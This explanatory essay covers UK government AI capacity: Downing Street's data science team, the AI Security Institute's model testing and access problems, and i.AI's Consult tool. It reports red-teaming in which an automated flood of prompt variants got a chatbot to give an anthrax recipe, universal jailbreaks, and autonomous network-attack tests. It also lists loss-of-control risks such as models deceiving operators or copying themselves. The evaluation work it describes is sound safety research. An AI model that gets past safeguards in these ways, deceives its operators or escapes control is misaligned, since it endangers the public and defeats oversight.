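# i.AI and the UK AI Safety Institute as investments in the state's technical capacity

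## Why ministers wanted technical staff in 2023, and No10's data science team

In 2023 the British government under Rishi Sunak created two teams of artificial intelligence specialists. The Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute (AISI) that November, tested frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, for dangerous abilities. The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI) built AI tools for departments and public services. The government had already tried putting technical people near the top. A small data science team (10DS) had worked in the Prime Minister's office at 10 Downing Street since 2020, and much of the reasoning behind the 2023 teams also applied to it.

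### State capacity and the case for hiring

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it decides to do. A minister with a law, a budget and a sensible plan can still fail if nobody on the staff can do the work or tell whether someone else has done it properly. In data and AI, state capacity depends heavily on the technical skill of the government's own employees. A government short of that skill can pay consultants, buy from software suppliers or take advice from AI companies, so it needs to justify employing specialists itself.

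Part of the case for technical staff is that someone in government has to be able to judge scientific advice. James Phillips, a neuroscientist who joined Boris Johnson's No10 in April 2020, gave an example in an interview with Statecraft, *How to Build the British ARPA*. British rules required every Covid test to be at least as sensitive as PCR, the laboratory method, which officials credited with catching 99% of infections. Phillips and others argued that speed and scale mattered as much, because a test that catches half of all cases, given to everyone, finds far more infections than a near-perfect test given to a few. Phillips says the officials who could have changed the rule lacked the scientific knowledge to weigh this argument and deferred to international bodies. The government changed its mind only in July, when Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser, put the argument to the chief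 scientific adviser and other experts in a single meeting. Phillips also argues that managers who don't understand a problem can't say which experts it needs, so a lack of skill at the top leads to poor hiring below. He was on the winning side of the testing dispute, which is a reason for some caution about his account of it, but his point about recruitment doesn't depend on that account.

Hiring consultants does not necessarily make up for a lack of technical staff. In September 2020 Ben Warner, a data scientist who advised Johnson, complained in an email that the team writing the Covid testing strategy was producing mediocre work even with support from Boston Consulting Group. He said this was because the government had staffed the team with policy officials and given it a hard technical problem. The *First Witness Statement of Ben Warner* (2023), his evidence to the public inquiry into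 the pandemic, reproduces the email. Warner was not opposed to outside suppliers. He had worked until September 2019 at Faculty, an AI company his brother co-founded, and had advised the government while there.

A software buyer who knows enough to tell a good bid from a bad one is usually called an "intelligent customer". The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2026) published an undated memo by someone who had built up 10DS and wanted a similar team in the Treasury, the finance ministry. The memo put the cost at about £2 million and said the team would pay for itself by cutting that much from the government's digital spending, a "rounding error" in the total. Such a saving is hard to verify because it comes from avoiding bad contracts.

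The AI companies know the most about the models but also sell them, which gives them a conflict of interest. In *A New National Purpose* (2023), Tony Blair, a former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader, argued that the government needed expertise free of that conflict, and that it could not regulate something it could neither understand nor predict.

### No10, the Cabinet Office and the departments

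What a technical team can do depends on where in government it is placed. The *Corporate Witness Statement of Simon Case* (2023), by the country's most senior civil servant at the time, describes how government divides its work. Ministers draw their powers from Acts of Parliament, the common law and the royal prerogative. Each department leads on its own subject and holds the data and expertise for it, as the Treasury does for the economy and the health department does for public health. The Cabinet Office helps ministers reach collective decisions and coordinates the departments. No10, the Prime Minister's own office, sets overall strategy, and the Prime Minister can rearrange its teams at will. A data team in No10 therefore has direct access to the Prime Minister, but it has no hospitals, benefits system or tax records of its own and must ask departments for almost everything it needs.

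A department recruits technical staff mainly for its own services and policies, while the Cabinet Office can recruit for the whole of government. When Warner arrived, the Cabinet Office housed the Government Digital Service, the central digital team, which also had a say over other departments' technology spending. No10 is small, and its units appear in the Cabinet Office's staffing data, as a minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *Cabinet Office and Prime Minister* (2025), a record of parliamentary questions. Ministers can hire faster by appointing special advisers, temporary civil servants whom they choose themselves. Warner came in as one mainly for speed, though he belonged to no party. But this route can supply only a few people. Phillips told Statecraft that a secretary of state has between one and three such advisers, and the Prime Minister seven or eight on policy.

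In 2023 the older division of the centre of government was still in place. Andy Burnham's government has since reorganised the centre, and in August 2026 Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) named the official who would run the 2026 AI Taskforce from a new Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet.

### How 10DS began

Accounts of 10DS usually start in 2020 with Cummings and Warner, which is roughly right, but they treat two roles as one and leave out a third person. Cummings recruited Warner, who started on 13 December 2019, the day after a general election. According to Warner, No10 then had nobody who specialised in science, analysis, data or technology. His first big job, in January 2020, shortly before the pandemic, was to check the analysis going to the Prime Minister on High Speed 2 (HS2), a planned railway.

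Cummings created the opportunity for 10DS, and Warner set it up in mid-2020 with special advisers, secondees, and people on loan from the Prime Minister's implementation unit and the Office for National Statistics. By early June Warner had decided that the obstacle to the team's growth was the lack of a permanent civil servant in charge. Without one, he thought, officials would not rely on the team or expect it to last. No10 advertised the post in July and appointed Laura Gilbert in September. Gilbert had a doctorate in particle physics and had been chief technology officer of a medical technology start-up. LSE's profile, *Laura Gilbert*, calls her the team's founding director and says she held the post until January 2025.

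10DS came out of a plan to rebuild the centre of government. It predates ChatGPT by more than two years, so it was not a response to the AI boom. Cummings told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that, apart from the pandemic, he had spent almost all his time on science, technology and data, and on reforming the civil service, particularly how No10, the Cabinet Office and the Treasury worked together.

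The memo that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published explains how a new team with no formal power got other officials to work with it. The team began by helping the private office, the officials who work most closely with the Prime Minister, with HS2 and Covid. It then built them a dashboard for tracking policy, which meant collecting data from departments. Once both sides had the same figures, meetings could move from what a trend was to why it was happening.

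Lewis Lloyd of the Institute for Government, a think tank, responded to the job advertisement for Gilbert's post with an article called *A No10 data science unit could create more problems than it solves*. Lloyd wrote that the trouble with government data lay in the departments, where much of it was poor, hard to share and stuck in old computer systems. A few engineers in No10 could improve very little of that. Lloyd also noted that the information pack did not mention ethics, and expected departments to turn defensive when a unit close to a combative Prime Minister offered them "challenge".

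### What the team did

10DS has stayed small. It had 23 people in April 2023. In July 2024 it had 21 full-time equivalent staff against a standing headcount of 25, and a budget of £2.347 million for the year, according to a minister's answer in Streetguide's *10 Downing Street* (2024). That comes to about £94,000 for each of the 25 posts.

Gilbert described the team's work in an April 2023 talk, which Carter reported for the technology site DIGIT in *Driving Data-led Decision-making in Government*. The team spent about 80% of its time building tools, mostly interactive dashboards, and took between 24 hours and seven days to turn a question into something a minister could use in a meeting. A dashboard for HS2 compared options by cost, journey time and when the public would see benefits. Gilbert admitted that value for money was hard to estimate for a railway, and offered relative rankings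 instead. Another tool, the Net Zero Map, let users choose which climate policies to fund and see how the cost and the country's energy mix would change up to 2050. The team would flag a decision that the evidence clearly did not support, but it did not tell ministers what to decide.

The team also used the dashboards to promote its work to other departments. Ministers who saw one in Downing Street would ask why their own offices had nothing like it, and what ministers want tends to happen quickly. The team spent the rest of its time running training and exercises such as the "pre-mortem", in which officials imagine that a project has failed and work backwards to the causes.

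In *Data Workspace meets Number 10* (2022), the Department for International Trade described how it handled a request from No10 for some of the department's data on foreign investment. Staff who knew the data wrote a query in SQL, the standard database language, and refined it until it extracted only what No10 needed. Scheduling software reran the query regularly and sent the results to rAPId, a system No10 had built to receive and store other departments' data. The Prime Minister's team used the figures to see how much foreign money was going into net zero projects in each region, and so to shape investment policy.

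The department called the process straightforward because it already had a well-kept data platform and people who could query it, so the two sides only had to connect their systems. This supports part of Lloyd's worry. Departments without such a platform could use a simpler method, dragging a spreadsheet file onto a rAPId web page. UKAuthority's *i.AI highlights work on rAPId data sharing solution* reported that 10DS released the code for anyone to use and that the Cabinet Office and Treasury were among its users.

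The team's influence on decisions is harder to establish. In Women in Data's *Laura Gilbert's journey from physics to policy in the age of AI*, Gilbert said that the team had modelled most of the large decisions that reached the Prime Minister during her four and a half years there. *Predicting the Future?* (Pignataro, 2026) summarises a talk in which she described policy experts dismissing her models. When asked in a 2024 parliamentary question for the objective and outcome of every project, the minister listed the team's programmes but would not discuss how policy was made (Parallel Parliament, *Prime Minister*, 2024). Outsiders can see that 10DS was busy and that ministers kept funding it, but they cannot compare decisions made with and without its help.

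### Evidence House

10DS had twenty-odd people, too few to supply a whole government with data scientists. It brought in some outsiders through the No10 Innovation Fellowships, which were year-long secondments for technical specialists. In Government Transformation's *Permission to go*, Warner remembered the fellowships as a pilot of around eight people. In January 2023, 10DS launched Evidence House for the much larger number of civil servants who could already code a little or wanted to learn.

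Evidence House ran training camps in Python programming, machine learning and randomised trials. It also ran hackathons, in which teams competed over several days to build a solution to a set problem, and then lent members out to develop the better ideas. After a hackathon on serious fraud, five members went on secondment to the National Crime Agency. Another dealt with the backlog of asylum claims, and Modern Civil Service's *Delivering government innovation with Evidence House* reported in July 2023 that the Home Office had taken several of the projects further. By then, Evidence House had more than 500 members.

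By the end of its first year, Evidence House had passed 1,000 participants and provided 17,500 hours of in-person teaching, according to Civil Service Careers' *What is Evidence House?*. That averages a little over two working days per person, which is enough to introduce somebody to Python but far too little to train an engineer. The programme may have mattered more as a way of finding people. Government Transformation's *Transforming government through innovation* describes it as a source of recruits for 10DS.

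### The argument in early 2023

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 changed why ministers wanted technical staff. In 2020, the argument had been that the Prime Minister needed to understand a forecast. By early 2023, ministers were worried that a few companies understood AI and the government did not. In November 2022 Sunak had already announced a scheme to recruit young AI researchers, and in April 2023 his government launched the Foundation Model Taskforce, later renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, with £100 million.

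Blair and Hague thought this was far too little. Their report of 13 June 2023 said that the few people able to build advanced AI were mostly in private laboratories and "definitely not in the Whitehall system", meaning the central civil service. Their best evidence was that the government's advisory bodies had missed the transformer, the design behind modern language models, until ChatGPT made headlines. They wanted ministers to dissolve the AI Council, an advisory group, and wind down the AI work of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science.

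In place of these they asked for several things:

- a Taskforce whose head reported directly to the Prime Minister, with the power to build its own team and more money than £100 million, which was less than a tenth of Google DeepMind's annual budget;
- a joint team between No10 and the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), working on AI first;
- "tours of duty", in which technical experts and executives from industry would spend a year in government;
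- Sentinel, a national laboratory to test advanced AI systems and work out how to control them.

Blair and Hague's proposal is weakest on accountability. They modelled their AI taskforce on the pandemic's Vaccine Taskforce, but conceded that the earlier body had a clear goal, to buy vaccines quickly, while an AI taskforce would first have to find its problems. They still wanted to exempt it from the Treasury's usual spending tests, arguing that nobody can predict what research will find. That is true, but the exemption would leave few ways to notice that a team is drifting. They also saw that tours of duty might give companies influence over their own regulation, and proposed a code of conduct, provided it was not onerous.

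They also wanted one Taskforce to pursue safe AI and to get the technology into use for the public good. The government ended up dividing that work between two teams:

- April 2023: the government launches the Foundation Model Taskforce. On the 27th Gilbert, speaking in Edinburgh, appeals for more technologists to join the government.
- 13 June 2023: Blair and Hague publish their report.
- 26–28 July 2023: Evidence House holds a hackathon on generative AI in London.
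- September 2023: the Taskforce takes the name Frontier AI Taskforce.
- November 2023: the Taskforce becomes AISI, and the government announces i.AI.
- 29 February 2024: Parliament receives the question about 10DS's projects. The minister's reply, two weeks later, puts i.AI at 30 people, already more than the team that set it up.

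## The AI Safety Institute and its hiring of researchers to test AI models

The Foundation Model Taskforce had £100 million from April 2023 but no chair until 18 June, when the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and co-author of an annual report on AI. In the UK government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, ministers promised a body like the pandemic's Vaccine Taskforce, with "the same agility and delegated authority". Hogarth would report directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary, who heads DSIT.

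Hogarth's appointment, which gave him access to the Prime Minister and permission to move quickly, came five days after Blair and Hague had asked for much the same reporting line. They had also wanted the Taskforce exempted from the Treasury's usual spending tests, but the government did not exempt it. In its first progress report, that September, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described itself as a start-up that "plays by the same rules as the rest of government". DSIT's most senior official was accountable for its money, the Treasury applied its normal controls, and the department's policy on conflicts of interest covered every appointment.

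Conflict-of-interest rules cost Hogarth a large potential gain. He had invested early in Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the Taskforce wanted to test, and sold his stake after he joined. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023. By May 2026 it was heading for a valuation of $900 billion, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times feature.

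### How the mission narrowed

The Taskforce had three tasks: to research and test the safety of advanced AI, to find new uses for AI in the public sector, and to strengthen Britain's own AI capabilities. When it became the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023, it kept only the first. The other two stayed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) as "policy functions", according to the department's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper.

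The Taskforce had been moving toward testing AI models for months. In June, ministers had made safety research a key focus for the period before the AI Safety Summit, which Britain was to host at Bletchley Park in November. By September, Hogarth was describing the Taskforce's whole mission as building a research team that could evaluate risks from the most advanced models. Blair and Hague had admitted that an AI taskforce would lack a clear goal at first. Testing provided one, and outsiders could check the work to some extent.

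The founding paper gave AISI three functions. It would evaluate advanced AI systems, carry out basic research on AI safety, and pass information between companies, governments, academics and the public. The early evaluations were to cover four areas:

- abilities that could help someone do harm, such as hacking or making biological weapons;
- effects on society, including bias, manipulation and damage to democracy;
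- the strength of a model's safeguards;
- loss of control, for instance through a model deceiving its operators or copying itself.

DSIT also limited AISI's role. The institute was not a regulator, would not declare any system "safe", and would take no responsibility for a company's decision to release a model. Its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI, which it could do without preventing a company from releasing something dangerous.

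### Counting the researchers

When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, DSIT had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar. Rajkumar had paused a PhD to join in April and had three years' experience in the field. Eleven weeks later, the Taskforce's team had more than 50 years of combined experience. By 30 October the total had reached 150 years, according to Hogarth's second progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023).

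Hogarth suggested, conditionally, that combined years of experience could measure state capacity in frontier AI. The measure has some merit. Researchers who have built or attacked large models at a company such as DeepMind know things that a policy official cannot learn by reading, and the companies were bidding hard for the same people. With a team of these researchers, DSIT could design its own tests instead of having to rely on the developers' tests.

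Almost any hiring would have looked impressive because the Taskforce started with only three years of combined frontier AI experience. The total is also the same for five people with ten years each as for fifty people with one, and it doesn't measure how much of their time the government had. Yarin Gal, the research director, kept his post at Oxford, and David Krueger of Cambridge came in to help plan the research before the summit. Testing also needs people who understand pathogens or computer networks, whose years in those fields would not count as frontier AI experience. The Taskforce found some of that knowledge in its partner organisations, which numbered 11 by October and included the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits. A total taken in the first few months can't show how many recruits stayed or whether ministers listened to them.

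Later reports used headcount, a more useful measure. AISI had over 30 technical researchers by May 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *DSIT annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026*, published in July 2026, put its technical staff at over 100.

The founding paper promised to repeat the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade if AISI could show it still needed the money. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute put its funding at £66 million a year. That is about £660,000 for each of a hundred technical staff, seven times the £94,000 per post at 10DS. The comparison is rough, because AISI also employs policy and operations staff and gives research grants, but testing frontier models clearly costs more than building dashboards. AISI also has priority access to publicly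 funded supercomputers. The New York Times put the government's total backing at £360 million and reported that AISI's American counterpart would receive about $10 million in 2026.

### How AISI tests a model

AISI can test a model before its release only if the developer gives it access. In June 2023, leading companies promised the Taskforce early or priority access to their models, and at the Bletchley summit they agreed to work with governments on safety evaluations. AISI also regularly tests models that are already on sale.

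*Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, describes three methods for testing models. The quickest is the automated benchmark, which asks a model hundreds of questions and scores the answers. In red-teaming, experts in a particular threat work through a scenario with the model and try to get dangerous help from it. In an uplift study, which is more like a medical trial, AISI gives ordinary users, such as novices or computer science students, a potentially harmful task and measures whether having the AI makes them better at it. This tests whether the dangerous knowledge a benchmark can detect is useful to a person who lacks it.

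The New York Times watched a red-teaming session in May 2026. Four specialists asked a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax, and it refused. They then used their own algorithm to send it thousands of variations on the request, until it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The same team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

In May 2024, AISI published its first technical results, from tests it had run the previous month on publicly available language models. The tests covered hacking, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and the ability to act autonomously. The models provided knowledge that people could use for good or harm in some areas and performed poorly in others. Even basic "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, got past their safeguards. By then, AISI had also tested one frontier model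 before its release. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reported that AISI had evaluated 16 models by its first anniversary and more than 30 by the end of 2025.

A much harder test followed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get the model for safety testing, and it published findings six days after the announcement. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. One was "capture the flag", where the model must break into a deliberately flawed system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of the expert-level challenges, a tier that no model could solve before April 2025.

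The second test, "The Last Ones", simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a human professional about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to AISI figures in BeInCrypto's *Claude Mythos Cracks 73% of Expert Cyber Tasks No AI Could Solve*. The simulated network had no monitoring and no security staff defending it, a limitation that The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* also stressed. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, poorly defended networks to which it already had access.

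A month later AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck, with only ten attempts each time. Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress because no model had completed it before.

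Repeating such tests over time lets AISI estimate a trend. In November 2025 it estimated that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling in a year. By February 2026 it had shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. A minister can plan around a doubling time more easily than around a single score. But the estimates depend on how much computing power the testers use, and in July 2026 AISI warned that low-budget tests can make a model look less capable than it is, as MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reported.

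AISI sends its results to the developer, which can then try to fix the faults. In 2025 its work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological risks found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new "universal" jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across many requests. AISI also briefs the security agencies and publishes some of its findings. Ilott and Leung explained that much of the material is too sensitive to release. Secrecy is reasonable for material such as instructions for making anthrax, but it also prevents outsiders from verifying much of AISI's record.

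### The change of name in 2025

On 14 February 2025 the Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of a Commons committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. His examples did not include bias or harm to democracy, which were both in the institute's founding paper.

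In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objected to AISI's new partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory. It took this as a sign that the government was turning towards the use of frontier AI in defence, and argued that such systems have security weaknesses of their own. But AISI continued its research on society. Later in 2025 it published a study in *Science*, with over 76,000 participants, of how chatbots change people's political opinions.

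### Access by consent

AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that in 2024 the Commons science committee found that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models before release, and asked the next government to name any company that had refused. Relations then improved, and by the end of 2025 Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere had signed memoranda with the government that included commitments to work with AISI.

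In September 2026 Anthropic did not give AISI its new model, Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) says this was the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release testing. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) repeats an official's explanation, "Because they're American companies". On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

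Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, counted 17 days between the two reports. The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had already held it back by 9 September. The memoranda helped little because the obstacle was a third party that had not signed any. Cavanaugh and Camilleri judge AISI "highly effective" but think it can no longer count on privileged access. They recommend that it rely more on work it can do without anyone's permission, such as developing Inspect, its free software for running evaluations, and helping to set standards for British firms that test AI.

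Parliament could give AISI a right to test models. In late 2024 Ilott and Leung wrote that the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing, and called this critical to its power and independence. Asked about statutory powers in July 2025, a minister said that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute*. In 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Reuters that he would consider a law requiring testing before release if it seemed useful, as IT Pro's *Reports* noted. That November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of such powers among ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety. The MPs on the committee called AISI's work invaluable but warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, or any action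 when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety.

The more serious weakness is that AISI cannot stop a developer from releasing a model the institute considers too dangerous. It could only tell ministers, who have no specific power to stop the release either. Guaranteeing early access by law is harder than critics sometimes suggest. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations, so a rule requiring tests before a model goes on sale in Britain would not have applied to it. The committee itself noted that most of the leading models come from American and Chinese firms beyond the reach of British law.

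In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published the day after the Telegraph's report, the AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote that it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers and would rather help the industry agree on good practice. This is understandable, since companies may show a research partner things they would keep from a regulator. AISI says it gets privileged access to companies' development methods, but the New York Times reported that its researchers do not receive information about how the top models are trained.

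Without early access, AISI could still test models once they were on sale, but it would lose time. In 2026 the AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. So when AISI finds a dangerous ability in a closed model, the government may have less than half a year before people can download something similar, and every week of delay in testing shortens that time.

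### The letter of November 2026

On 29 November 2026 AISI's directors warned the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, who had taken office that July, that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They believed that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they wrote that they "remain highly uncertain". Current safety methods had "significant limitations", and there was no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

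Burnham read two passages aloud to a committee of senior MPs the next day, and his office published the letter that afternoon. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) contains the transcript. He called AISI "a global asset" and credited Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, with founding it. He then proposed four principles: human control of AI at every level, openness from developers about risks and incidents, independent checks on how they manage those risks, and the use of AI for good.

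This is the best public evidence that AISI's advice reaches the top of government. In 2023 DSIT had a single researcher who could have drafted such a warning. Three years later the Prime Minister quoted one to Parliament within a day of receiving it. The letter was only one of the things that changed his mind. Burnham told MPs that he had also been talking to other leaders and to the AI companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry had told him intervention was needed. He also cited a jump in AI-assisted cyber-attacks, with more reports in November than in the previous six months combined.

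Burnham's third principle would extend AISI's kind of work beyond what the companies promised in 2023. He suggested that independent experts might work inside the AI laboratories to check how developers were managing the risks. He did not announce a law requiring this, and presented all four principles as the start of a conversation to continue during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

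## i.AI and its engineers building AI tools for departments

When the Taskforce became AISI in November 2023, it gave up the job of finding uses for AI in the public sector. The same month, Oliver Dowden, the Deputy Prime Minister, announced the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a Cabinet Office team that would do this by writing software. It would work with departments wherever AI seemed likely to save the most money or improve a service.

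i.AI first advertised 30 posts, for engineers, product managers and others, at salaries from £64,700 to £149,990, according to ITPro's *UK Government starts to recruit Incubator for AI team*. One of the recruits' first tasks was to find out which government systems held data that AI could use.

The GOV.UK page *Incubator for Automation and Innovation* lists a Cabinet Office software team of that name, also shortened to i.AI, which later became the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence. ITPro was already using the newer name when the team hired its first staff, so the older one can't have been used much in public.

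### Staff and money

i.AI had 30 staff by 29 February 2024, when Dowden, in *Deputy Prime Minister speech on AI for Public Good*, promised to expand it to 70. The 40 newcomers would concentrate on getting finished products into wide use, as Bew (2024), in *Welcome to the i.AI*, explained. In mid-2026 the team had about 60 people, most of them from outside the civil service, according to the Incubator for AI's *About us*. That was still ten short of Dowden's figure more than two years after he gave it.

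i.AI estimated that it would need £101 million over the five years to 2028–29, according to the National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024). This was a forecast of what the team would require and not a grant. It works out at about £20 million a year, or £290,000 for each of 70 staff, against £94,000 per post at 10DS and roughly £660,000 per technical employee at AISI. i.AI also had to provide shared data and AI systems for other teams, which may explain part of its cost.

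On the day of Dowden's speech, Ford reported in *Deputy Prime Minister sets out government plans for AI at Imperial* that the government would spend £110 million on rolling out AI across public services, while the £101 million was i.AI's estimate of its own needs. The two sums may overlap. The technology industry's trade body, techUK, presented i.AI's expansion as part of how the government would deliver the funding package in *UK Government doubles down efforts to deploy AI across the public sector* (2024).

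### From an idea to a working tool

i.AI's projects start with a problem that a minister, a department or one of its own engineers has noticed. The team builds a prototype, tries it on real work with the officials who would use it, and then expands it, hands it to another organisation or stops. Its best-documented tool is Consult, which sorts the public's responses to government consultations.

The government runs 500 to 700 consultations a year, depending on which part of government is counting, and some draw more than 100,000 responses. According to *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025), analysts usually read some of the responses and list common themes, then go through every response and mark which themes it contains. Many departments pay contractors to do this.

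Consult automates most of the work but leaves two points where officials can intervene:

1. The software adds background to each consultation question, so that the question makes sense on its own.
2. A language model labels each answer as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal.
3. The model lists the themes in each batch of answers, merges the duplicates and rewords the themes neutrally. A consultation on advertising unhealthy food might produce "freedom of choice".
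4. Officials who know the policy add, merge or delete themes.
5. The model matches each answer to any themes that apply and gives a reason.
6. Officials check the matches and correct them, and a dashboard shows how often each theme came up.

In May 2025 the model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to the transparency record DSIT published that month. i.AI's engineers had written the chain of instructions, the checks on the output and the surrounding software, but had not trained the model further. They had also tried BERTopic, an existing tool for finding topics in text, but users found its topics hard to understand and could not easily supply their own.

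### How closely Consult matches people

i.AI's evaluations mostly use the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. For a single answer, it is twice the number of themes that both sides chose, divided by the total number of themes each side chose. If Consult picks themes A and B and a reviewer picks A, B and C, the score is 4 divided by 5, or 0.8. The evaluators then average the scores over all the answers.

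| Consultation | Consult against a reviewer | Reviewers against each other |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures, Scottish Government | 0.76 | 0.81, from an earlier test |
| Review of the water industry | 0.79 and 0.82, for two groups | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits and employment support | 0.816 | 0.710 |

Consult was first used live on the Scottish consultation. Six officials checked its work on more than 2,000 responses and left its themes unchanged for 60% of answers. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes the largest test, on the benefits consultation, in which 125 people took part. In the first phase, two reviewers separately checked 1,000 answers to each of 17 questions, and pairs of reviewers gave identical themes for 65% of the answers. In the second, single reviewers checked another 70,738 answers and left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of them. i.AI found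 no difference in accuracy between respondents with and without a disability.

i.AI concluded that Consult was at least as good as a human process, but the design favours Consult. Reviewers did not start from a blank form. They saw Consult's themes and corrected them with tick boxes, so a hurried reviewer who changed nothing counted as agreeing. Starting from Consult's answers also skews the comparison between people. Suppose two reviewers each leave 73% of answers alone and make their edits independently. Both will leave the same answer alone only about 53% of the time. Consult can then look closer to each reviewer than they are to each other, even if it is no better than either of them.

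An older and much smaller test seems to have avoided this problem. In November 2024, two policy advisers each labelled 200 answers to each of three questions, and a senior adviser decided the correct labels. DSIT reported that the two advisers matched the senior adviser on 70% to 73% of themes, while Consult matched on 62%. The advisers also made procedural mistakes, such as skipping a response, in about 2.5% of cases, and Consult made none. i.AI has changed the tool since, so the result is weak evidence of how Consult performs today, but repeating the test with a current model would cost little.

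Makinson and colleagues argue that exact matches matter less than the ranking of themes, since policy officials mostly want to know which arguments came up most. On average, themes in the Scottish test differed by about one place or less between Consult's ranking and the reviewers'. The question the evaluators chose as an example is less reassuring than they suggest. Consult put one theme first with 318 answers and another second with 277. The reviewers counted 250 and 329 for the same two themes, which reversed the order. The top three themes were the same in both rankings, as the evaluators said, but the most common theme was different.

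Consult was weakest at detecting missing themes. In Scotland, it marked 47 answers as containing a theme not on the list, while reviewers marked 793. i.AI later had officials choose from a longer list of themes before the matching began. In the benefits test, reviewers found 4.5% of answers fell outside the list, compared with 14% in Scotland.

### The £80 million saving

Dowden said in February 2024 that Consult could save up to £80 million a year in central government alone. That maximum is four times what the government later estimated it spent on analysing consultations. In May 2025, in *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*, it estimated that officials spent 75,000 days a year on this work, at a cost of £20 million. The Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* also gives the cost as £20 million.

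Contractors' fees might explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. i.AI says outside analysis costs up to £100,000 per consultation. If the government paid that maximum for 700 consultations, the highest annual count, it would spend £70 million a year.

The published results measure time and the cost of running the tool, not money that a department has stopped spending. The best example is the water review. The government said in *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* that Consult sorted over 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and that experts spent 22 hours checking the results. The checking averaged less than two seconds per response, so the experts cannot have read every response in that time. The team also read the responses from stakeholders by hand.

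According to the same announcement, Consult's results matched those of at least one of the two groups of experts 83% of the time, while the groups' results matched each other only 55% of the time. Consult had two chances to match, so the F1 scores are a fairer guide.

How much Consult saves depends on how much checking officials think they can skip. In Scotland, officials checked every response, taking a median of 23 seconds on each. They told i.AI they would like to check only a share but were not yet confident enough. DSIT also acknowledged legal concerns about whether a department that relies on AI has properly read and considered the responses. Few departments can use Consult yet. In September 2026 i.AI was turning away new consultations and planned a wider release in 2027.

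### Redbox, Minute and Extract

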